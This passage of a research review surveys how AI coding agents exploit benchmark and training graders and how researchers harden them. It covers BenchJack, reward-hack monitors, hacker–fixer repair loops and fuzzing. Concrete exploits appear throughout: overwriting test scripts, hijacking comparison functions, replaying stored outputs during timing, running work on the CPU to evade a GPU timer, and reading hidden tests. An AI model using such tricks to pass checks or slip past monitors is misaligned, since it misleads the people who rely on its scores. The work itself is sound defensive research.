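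In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. The tool also matched 14 of 21 defects that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently, so reading evidently finds real problems.

The 25.7% figure covers major issues, which the researchers define as those that make a task unsolvable. An exploitable task is too easy to pass, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of exploitable graders. Leaving out the tasks with issues raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, which suggests that most of the flaws there had been lowering models' scores. The tool also looks for graders that accept trivially wrong answers, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could get such an answer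 accepted.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's evaluation code, list the flaws and build a working exploit. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions a model would have in a normal run. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack's exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task.

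BenchJack reported 219 flaws in eight classes, such as weak separation between the agent and the evaluator, answers that the agent can access, and trust in output that the agent can alter. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Many single-task bugs barely changed the share of tasks that an attacker could pass, while one flaw in shared code could make every task exploitable. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of exploit resistance. Flaws that affect every task are also more dangerous in training.

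The researchers' first round of patches shows why the attacker has to adapt. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack then attacked the patched benchmarks afresh and found new ones. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Replaying only the old exploits would have suggested that almost all the patches had worked. Terminal Wrench, the collection of 3,632 recorded exploits, is likewise useful for checking that known holes stay closed but can't reveal new ones.

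BenchJack's results are still not a full test of exploit resistance. The main results for patched benchmarks are rates of successful exploitation, which a patch could bring to zero by rejecting every solution, including correct ones. Claude Code also ran both the attacker and the patcher, so the patches were never tested against an attacker built on a different model, let alone a stronger one.

### Benchmarks for monitors

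A grader can include a monitor, a model that reads an agent's work and withholds reward when it detects cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark for monitors. It has 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, 268 with cheating and 249 without, which three software engineers reviewed. Monitors are scored by F1, which penalizes both missed cheating and false alarms. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several.

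Monitors get very different scores on other collections. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on the problems with sound tests, although the whole dataset had only 12 examples of misbehaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real projects. As with test suites, the score depends heavily on which wrong work the benchmark includes.

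All three collections are fixed, so none of them shows how well a monitor would work as part of a grader. If a policy loses reward whenever the monitor catches it cheating, training favours the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. Comparing sessions might also help less during training, because Deshpande and colleagues found that monitors did better when more of the sessions in a group were honest. As an exploit spreads, fewer sessions are honest, so detection could get worse.

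### Rewards that models write for simulated robots

Robotics is the exception, because researchers there have scored model-written graders by training on them. In Eureka (2023), a language model writes reward functions that grade simulated robots. A policy trains on the written reward, and a separate task metric measures how well the policy did. Wan and colleagues list Eureka among the methods that use a model to write the checking code. They note that some of these methods rank the code by a task metric, while others only test whether it runs.

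Suppose a model has to write a reward for training a four-legged robot to run. The reward might add points for forward speed and an upright body, and subtract points for wasted energy. After training, the distance the robot covers shows whether it learned to run. If the robot learned to lunge forward and fall over because a lunge produces a burst of speed, the reward will be high even though the distance is short.

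This procedure tests a reward by training a policy on it, which is the requirement that other benchmarks have the most difficulty meeting. The policy adapts to the reward, so a reward that doesn't distinguish good running from bad will usually produce a bad runner. But the final distance also depends on how easily the policy can learn from the reward. A reward of 1 for finishing the course and 0 otherwise would be hard to cheat, but a robot that has never finished would learn nothing from it. Success with one small policy also doesn't show that the reward would resist exploitation by a stronger one.

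Training in simulation is fast enough to repeat for each candidate reward, because the policy is usually a small network and a computer can simulate many copies of the robot at once. The simulator also tracks the robot's exact position, so measuring the distance takes almost no computation.

Language-model agents have none of these advantages. Lyu and colleagues' experiments with AI judges used 256 responses per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 responses per training run. At that rate, comparing ten grader-writing models with three training runs each would take about 2.3 million responses. The 2,225 agent runs in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $2,500, or $1.12 each. At that price per response, the comparison would cost about $2.6 million, excluding the computation for updating the weights. A small open model would be much cheaper, but it might miss exploits that a stronger policy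 would find.

Direct attacks cost far less. Zeng and colleagues tested Terminal Bench graders with three attempts on each of 102 tasks, which would cost about $340 per attacker at the same price. The lower cost probably explains why studies of graders for agents report attack success rates rather than training results.

Another obstacle, besides cost, is that coding tasks rarely have a direct measure of success like the distance a robot covers. If a cheap and reliable measure of correctness existed for a task, the task's author would use it as the grader. A benchmark can partly get around this because, unlike training, it doesn't need a verdict on every response. It can use expensive checks, such as human review or a very large hidden test suite, on a sample of the policy's work.

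### Rescoring with graders the policy never saw

Wan and colleagues propose a way to measure exploitation during an existing training run. At each checkpoint, they take the attempts that the training grader passed, give them to a panel of graders the policy has not trained on, and report the share that the panel rejects. The panel should accept attempts from a policy that has really improved and reject those from one that has only learned to satisfy the training grader.

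The survey also suggests a summary for the whole run. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the rise in the training grader's score between the first and last checkpoints, and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ the rise in the panel's score. The share of the gain that transfers is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

For example, if the training grader's score rises from 40% to 80% while the panel's rises from 35% to 45%, the ratio is 10/40, so the panel's gain is a quarter of the training grader's. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the policy's reward rose. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with digit codes, acceptance rose by 29.9 points and true correctness fell by 28.3, so a perfect panel would have given a ratio of about −0.95. The ratio is unstable when the training grader's score has barely changed, so the survey recommends reporting both gains alongside it.

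The proposal is for robots, but Mahmoud and colleagues did something very similar when they had a panel of frontier models recheck their rubric judges during training. For coding tasks, the panel could be test suites that other models wrote for the same task. Some of these suites would reject correct programs, as the larger suites in Zhang's experiment did. A rise in the panel's rejections during training is more informative than the level at any one checkpoint, because errors that stay constant don't affect the change.

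The panel's test suites also have to run through different scripts from the training grader's. Otherwise, an exploit that hijacks the shared scripts will get past all of them. A grader may look robust only because the policy trained against it was weak or the training run was short, so a fair comparison needs the same policy, tasks and amount of training for every grader.

### The benchmark that doesn't exist yet

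Wan and colleagues report that a shared benchmark of exploitability "has yet to appear" for learned graders in robotics. There seems to be none for coding agents' graders either. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv on December 6, 2026 found no benchmark that ranks models by how well the graders they write resist exploitation. The searches could have missed one that appeared only on a company's website or in a journal.

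The closest match is the October 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues. Two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, repaired graders for terminal and kernel-writing tasks. Three stronger models that had not worked on the repairs then attacked the repaired graders, and the researchers measured how often models could still solve the tasks legitimately. In June, Zhong and colleagues had similarly tested repairs by Gemini 3 Flash against stronger attackers. Both designs meet every requirement except the check against training.

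Zeng and colleagues' results still don't show which models write the best graders, because the study used only one repairing model for each collection of tasks, and that model repaired existing graders instead of writing new ones. Their measure also relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the attackers and also classified passing attempts as exploits or legitimate solutions. If Sol misclassified a subtle exploit as legitimate, the grader would look more robust than it was.

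Ranking models by the graders they write would need only modest changes. Each model would write graders for the same tasks, and the same held-out attackers would try to exploit all of them. Running the graders on known legitimate solutions, including some that differ from the reference, would show which graders reject correct work.

Training runs on a few of the graders could then test whether attack success predicts what a policy learns, much as RewardBench 2 did for reward models. The most informative graders would be those that do well on a fixed pool of wrong solutions but badly against attackers, or the reverse, because the two scores lead to opposite predictions about them.

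## How much does repeated attack and repair improve a grader?

Repeated attack and repair makes a grader much harder to exploit when the model can't see the grader's code, and moderately harder when it can. In the October 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that successfully exploited the grader on Terminal Bench fell from 69.9% to 12.1% without the code, and from 99.3% to 63.1% with it. Isolating the grader accounted for about two thirds of the drop without the code, while the repairs that followed accounted for nearly all of the drop with it.

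### An attacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues call their method the hacker–fixer loop. Language models play three roles in each round:

1. The hacker tries to pass the grader without solving the task. It gets three attempts, and later attempts come with summaries of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the grader robust.
2. The fixer reads the record of the successful exploit and edits a copy of the grader to block it. If it thinks the attempt was a legitimate solution, it can leave the grader alone.
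3. The solver attempts the patched task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

In the next round, the hacker attacks the patched grader. In the sorting example, the hacker might submit the lookup program, and the fixer might add [2, 1] as a fourth test. The hacker could then store a fourth answer, which would push the fixer towards testing on random lists. A cruder patch could reject every program that contains an `if`. That would stop the lookup program but also reject many genuine sorting algorithms. The solver is there to catch this kind of mistake.

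Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read the grader's code, which a policy in training normally can't do. They did this because seeing the code helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without it. They also let fixers share patches between tasks that use the same grading scripts.

### From 62% to 0% on KernelBench, from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench

Gemini 3 Flash served as both the hacker and the fixer. To test the result, the researchers collected 15 published ways to exploit KernelBench and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 133 attacks based on them. Before hardening, 62% of these attacks earned a reported speedup of at least twelvefold, and afterwards none did. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

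These zeros are less conclusive than they look, partly because they come from a single task, although the other tasks share its grader. The researchers also wrote the attacks once and rescored them against each version of the grader, so the attackers never had a chance to respond to a patch. The result is therefore still a static score, though the pool of attacks is far more hostile than the pool used in any test-writing benchmark.

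The KernelBench run also saved time by checking patches against the reference solution instead of having a model solve the task. One patch disabled Python's `inspect` module to stop submissions from examining the grader while it ran. That module is required by PyTorch's `load_inline` function, which is the standard way to submit a custom CUDA kernel and the one the task instructions demonstrate. The reference solution never calls `load_inline`, so the patch passed the check, and the final grader rejected every honest kernel from both test models.

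After the loop, the researchers showed a fixer one of the rejected kernels and asked for the smallest change to the grader that would let it pass. Honest pass rates rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and attack success stayed at zero. But when they loosened the fifth-round grader in the same way, Gemini's attack success rate without hints rose from 0% to 61%, because much of that grader's apparent robustness had come from rejecting everything.

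On Terminal Bench, a model played the solver. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of published exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, for example, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test blocked programs that faked convergence but also rejected honest solutions that added regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting.

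The published Terminal Bench exploits were hard to block because they hijack the tools that run the tests, and in this study the agent and the tests shared a container. The most successful one leaves a background process running to overwrite the test script as soon as it appears. Its success rate fell only from 87% to 73%.

Some tasks may be impossible to grade properly in a container. In one task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the container.

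### Isolation first, then the loop

Zeng and colleagues isolated the grader before starting the loop. They ran the reference solution in a throwaway container, noted which files it changed, and used those changes to list the files that a separate grading container would receive. The fixer could edit the list as well as the grader, because a list that is too broad lets tampered tests or libraries into the grading container.

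GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the ones used for testing, then attacked and repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds. Each patch had to pass three checks: a model reviewed it for weakened tests, every stored honest solution had to pass again, and a new solver had to complete the task without seeing the reference solution or the grader. In one case, a patch passed all 11 stored solutions, but the new solver failed because it had put part of its program in a file that the patch had left off the list. The fixer then added the file.

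Stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs then attacked each grader in three ways:

- **Unhinted:** the attacker gets the task, its working environment and the goal of earning reward without solving it.
- **Hinted:** the attacker also gets descriptions of eight published exploits.
- **Verifier-aware:** the attacker gets the grader's current code and the list of transferred files, but no descriptions of exploits.

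The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of attempts.

| State of the graders | Honest solves | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
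| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The success rate of unhinted attacks had nearly levelled off after five rounds, but that of verifier-aware attacks was still falling at the end, so more rounds would probably have helped. The whole process cost about $1.45 per task in model fees. Honest solves fell by two points, much less than in the June study.

The hardened graders are still far from secure. When given the code, Opus 5 got past the grader at least once in three attempts on 72% of the tasks.

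Repair worked much better when Luna could read the grader's code, which it needed to find the flaws that mattered against a stronger model. Without that access, 15 rounds of repair left Opus 5's verifier-aware success at 91.2% and its unhinted success at 25.8%.

The loop also helped on the other two collections. On SETA, where isolation had helped least, it cut Opus 5's unhinted success from 62.8% to 35.1% and its verifier-aware success from 95.1% to 74.2%. Honest solves also fell by six points. On KernelBench, unhinted success fell to zero, but verifier-aware success was still 81.1%.

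### One repair from stored attacks or a new search each round

Collecting many attacks first and fixing them all at once takes less compute than repeated attack and repair. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the same isolated graders, with and without "gates", their term for the checks that protect honest solutions. Luna gathered up to 15 successful attacks per task, in at most 45 attempts, and the fixer then made a single repair.

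| Repair of the isolated graders | Honest solves | Unhinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single repair, gated | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Single repair, ungated | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Continuing loop, gated | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Continuing loop, ungated | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Verifier-aware attacks succeeded 20 percentage points less often after the continuing loop than after the single repair when both used the gates, and 15 points less often when neither did. Even the gated loop had a lower attack success rate than the ungated single repair (63.1% versus 72.5%), and it accepted more honest work.

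The loop also used more computation, costing about $153 in total compared with $25, and the researchers say this may explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because after two rounds, with at most six attack attempts per task, the gated loop had already reduced verifier-aware success to 76.8%, compared with 83.3% for the gated single repair. This comparison isn't clean either, since two rounds give the fixer more chances to write a good patch.

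The stored attacks missed some of the grader's weaknesses in a task about fixing a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. Isolation still involved copying the whole project folder to the grading container, so a submission could bring its own tests. The fixer limited the transfer to one source file and added tests that the agent couldn't touch. The hacker then replaced the NumPy function that those tests used to compare results with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer moved the comparisons directly into the tests.

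The single repair also added protected tests, but it kept the NumPy function. None of the stored attacks had targeted that function, presumably because the original grader had flaws that were easier to exploit. With access to the code, Opus 5 got past the grader that had been repaired once in all three attempts, but it never got past the loop's final version.

Even a long search for exploits can end while the grader is still exploitable. In a KernelBench task about computing averages, the hacker at one point returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros while the timer ran. After the fixer began checking every timed result, the hacker stored one correct answer and reused it, because the inputs never changed. The fixer then supplied a new input for every timed call. The next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the grader robust. Opus 5 later beat it by doing the computation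 on the CPU, where the GPU timer couldn't measure it. Zeng, Liu and Lin also switched to new inputs for every timed call when a stored-output attack beat one of the graders in *Multi-step SWE*.

### Why known exploits are a poor test of a repair

Before isolation, descriptions of published exploits raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.9% to 95.4%. After isolation, Opus 5 succeeded less often with the descriptions (18.3%) than without them (30.1%), and the other two attackers also did worse with them. Most likely, the descriptions led the attackers to try tricks that isolation had already blocked and to spend less effort looking for new ones. As with BenchJack's first patches, testing only known exploits would have made the isolated graders look far more secure than they were.

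In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) found a similar problem when repairing tasks that had produced unearned passes, where the agent gets full credit without showing the ability the task is meant to test. They had models judge 3,810 passing runs from five groups of tasks and trace confirmed cheating to the flaw that allowed it. A common flaw was a Git history that still contained the official fix.

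In one task, an early repair blocked the Git command that an agent had used to read protected material. Replaying that command then failed, but one of seven fresh attempts read the hidden test from a readable copy elsewhere in the container. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish closing a route, which means the recorded exploit no longer works, from closing a channel, which means no fresh attempt reaches the same information by any route.

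Another task asked for a digital model of a robot arm, and three AI models had downloaded an existing one from different places. Blocking one address would have left the others open, so the researchers cut off outside network access. In fresh attempts, Claude Fable 5 solved the task honestly once, and all the other attempts failed. The one success showed that the repaired task could still be solved, which it must be to be useful in training. The researchers repaired only three tasks, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

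### Fuzzing a grader without an attacker

A grader's author can also look for flaws without having a model attack the grader. Fuzzing, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes it, alters answers to simple tasks in known ways, such as by putting the right number in the working and a wrong one at the end. It then runs each answer through the grader and a stricter version of it. Any wrong answer that only the stricter version rejects points to a missing check.

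A deliberately buggy grader for small Python functions accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, some of which just printed the expected text. Requiring the function to return its answer cut the number accepted to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. The zero is unsurprising because the bugs, the wrong programs and the stricter graders all came from the same paper.

The tests on existing tools are more informative. `math-verify`, a checker of mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by the paper's standard. All 10 mentioned the right value but didn't state it properly as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, compared with 90 for `math-verify`. A third tool rejected all 80 faulty commands it received, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A false-positive rate of zero therefore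 means little without a count of the answers the grader could read.

Rajan has since used a similar technique on graders for scientific tasks, altering the reference solution's output by scaling it, shuffling rows or inserting invalid numbers. Five of the 40 graders accepted output that was clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward when the locations of those values were missing. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had attacked these tasks without exploiting any of the five. Fuzzing would be unlikely to find a fake software package or a hijacked timer, so it works best alongside attacks.

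### When a model decides what counts as an exploit

An attack that passes the grader may have solved the task legitimately instead of exploiting a flaw. In the hacker–fixer studies, a language model usually judges which happened. If the judge labels a legitimate solution as an exploit, it inflates the attack success rate and may lead the fixer to block a valid method. If it labels an exploit as legitimate, the flaw stays hidden. This is a particular concern in Zeng and colleagues' study because the judge was also one of the attackers.

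Rajan's revised audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that these mistakes can be common. The original version counted 14 of 49 tasks as accepting wrong patches, but on three of them the only passing "exploits" were the real fix, so the revised count is 11 tasks (22.4%). When Rajan asked Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches without showing it the real fix, 31% of its passing patches were the real fix anyway, perhaps because fixing a small bug is the easiest way to pass the tests.

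Judging repairs by reading them was even less reliable. In one run, a judge model concluded that new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks. Rajan ran the tests on the real fix and the exploits, and confirmed only one of the seven repairs. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking the repaired grader again instead of asking a model to judge the repair.

The judges in the Scale AI study did better on a small check. Two researchers labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched their labels on all 31, though these were presumably the easier cases.

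### Repairing graders while the policy trains

Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker. With the same prompt, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed on 57.8% of Rajan's 49 tasks, compared with 22.4% for the older Sonnet 4. None of these attackers had trained against the graders. They followed a prompt and had a handful of attempts per task, whereas a policy in training can gradually learn what a grader rewards.

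*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that hardening a task before training can't remove every shortcut, because some depend on how the policy gathers information, for example by looking up the original fix. The researchers added a model to monitor the policy's behaviour during training.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) repaired graders during training. They trained Qwen3-4B for 160 steps of GRPO on 256 Python tasks with eight kinds of weak grader. When automatic checks flagged a passing answer as suspicious, the answer kept its reward, but a larger model repaired the grader for later steps. A repair had to block the exploit and still accept known good solutions. They compared this with repairing the graders once, before training, and tried both methods with and without copying fixes to similar tasks.

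| When the repairs happened | Tasks repaired | Exploits among training answers | New tasks solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, with copying | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training | 81 | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| During training, with copying | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

This is direct evidence that repairing graders can produce a much better policy. The evidence for repairing them *during* training is weaker. Once the researchers copied the early fixes to similar tasks, exploits nearly disappeared even though 64 tasks were still unrepaired, probably because the exploits no longer earned reward often enough to spread. The remaining five-point gap in tasks solved is well within the margin of error, and each row reports only one run. The repairs before training also relied on a fairly limited search, so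 a loop like Zeng and colleagues' might have found more of the flaws.

Repairing during training was more clearly useful for ordinary gaps in tests. The graders for 32 further tasks were already well isolated but had only two or three tests each. One task's examples covered only the inputs 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Isolation can't prevent this kind of exploit. Lu and colleagues generated new inputs, looked for passing programs that gave different outputs on them, and turned those cases into tests. This cut exploits on these tasks from 22.3% to 2.1%.

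Exploits were easy to find in this experiment because the researchers had first fine-tuned the policy on 3,000 examples of cheating and 8,000 honest ones. The experiment also used a small model that edited code in a single turn, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for an agent with hours of access to a container.

Repairs were less effective when they began after the policy had learned to cheat. When Lu and colleagues began repairing graders for such a policy, exploits in training fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. But on new tasks with unrepaired graders, 85.7% of its answers were still exploits after 80 more steps. The policy trained with repairs from the beginning produced no exploits on those tasks.
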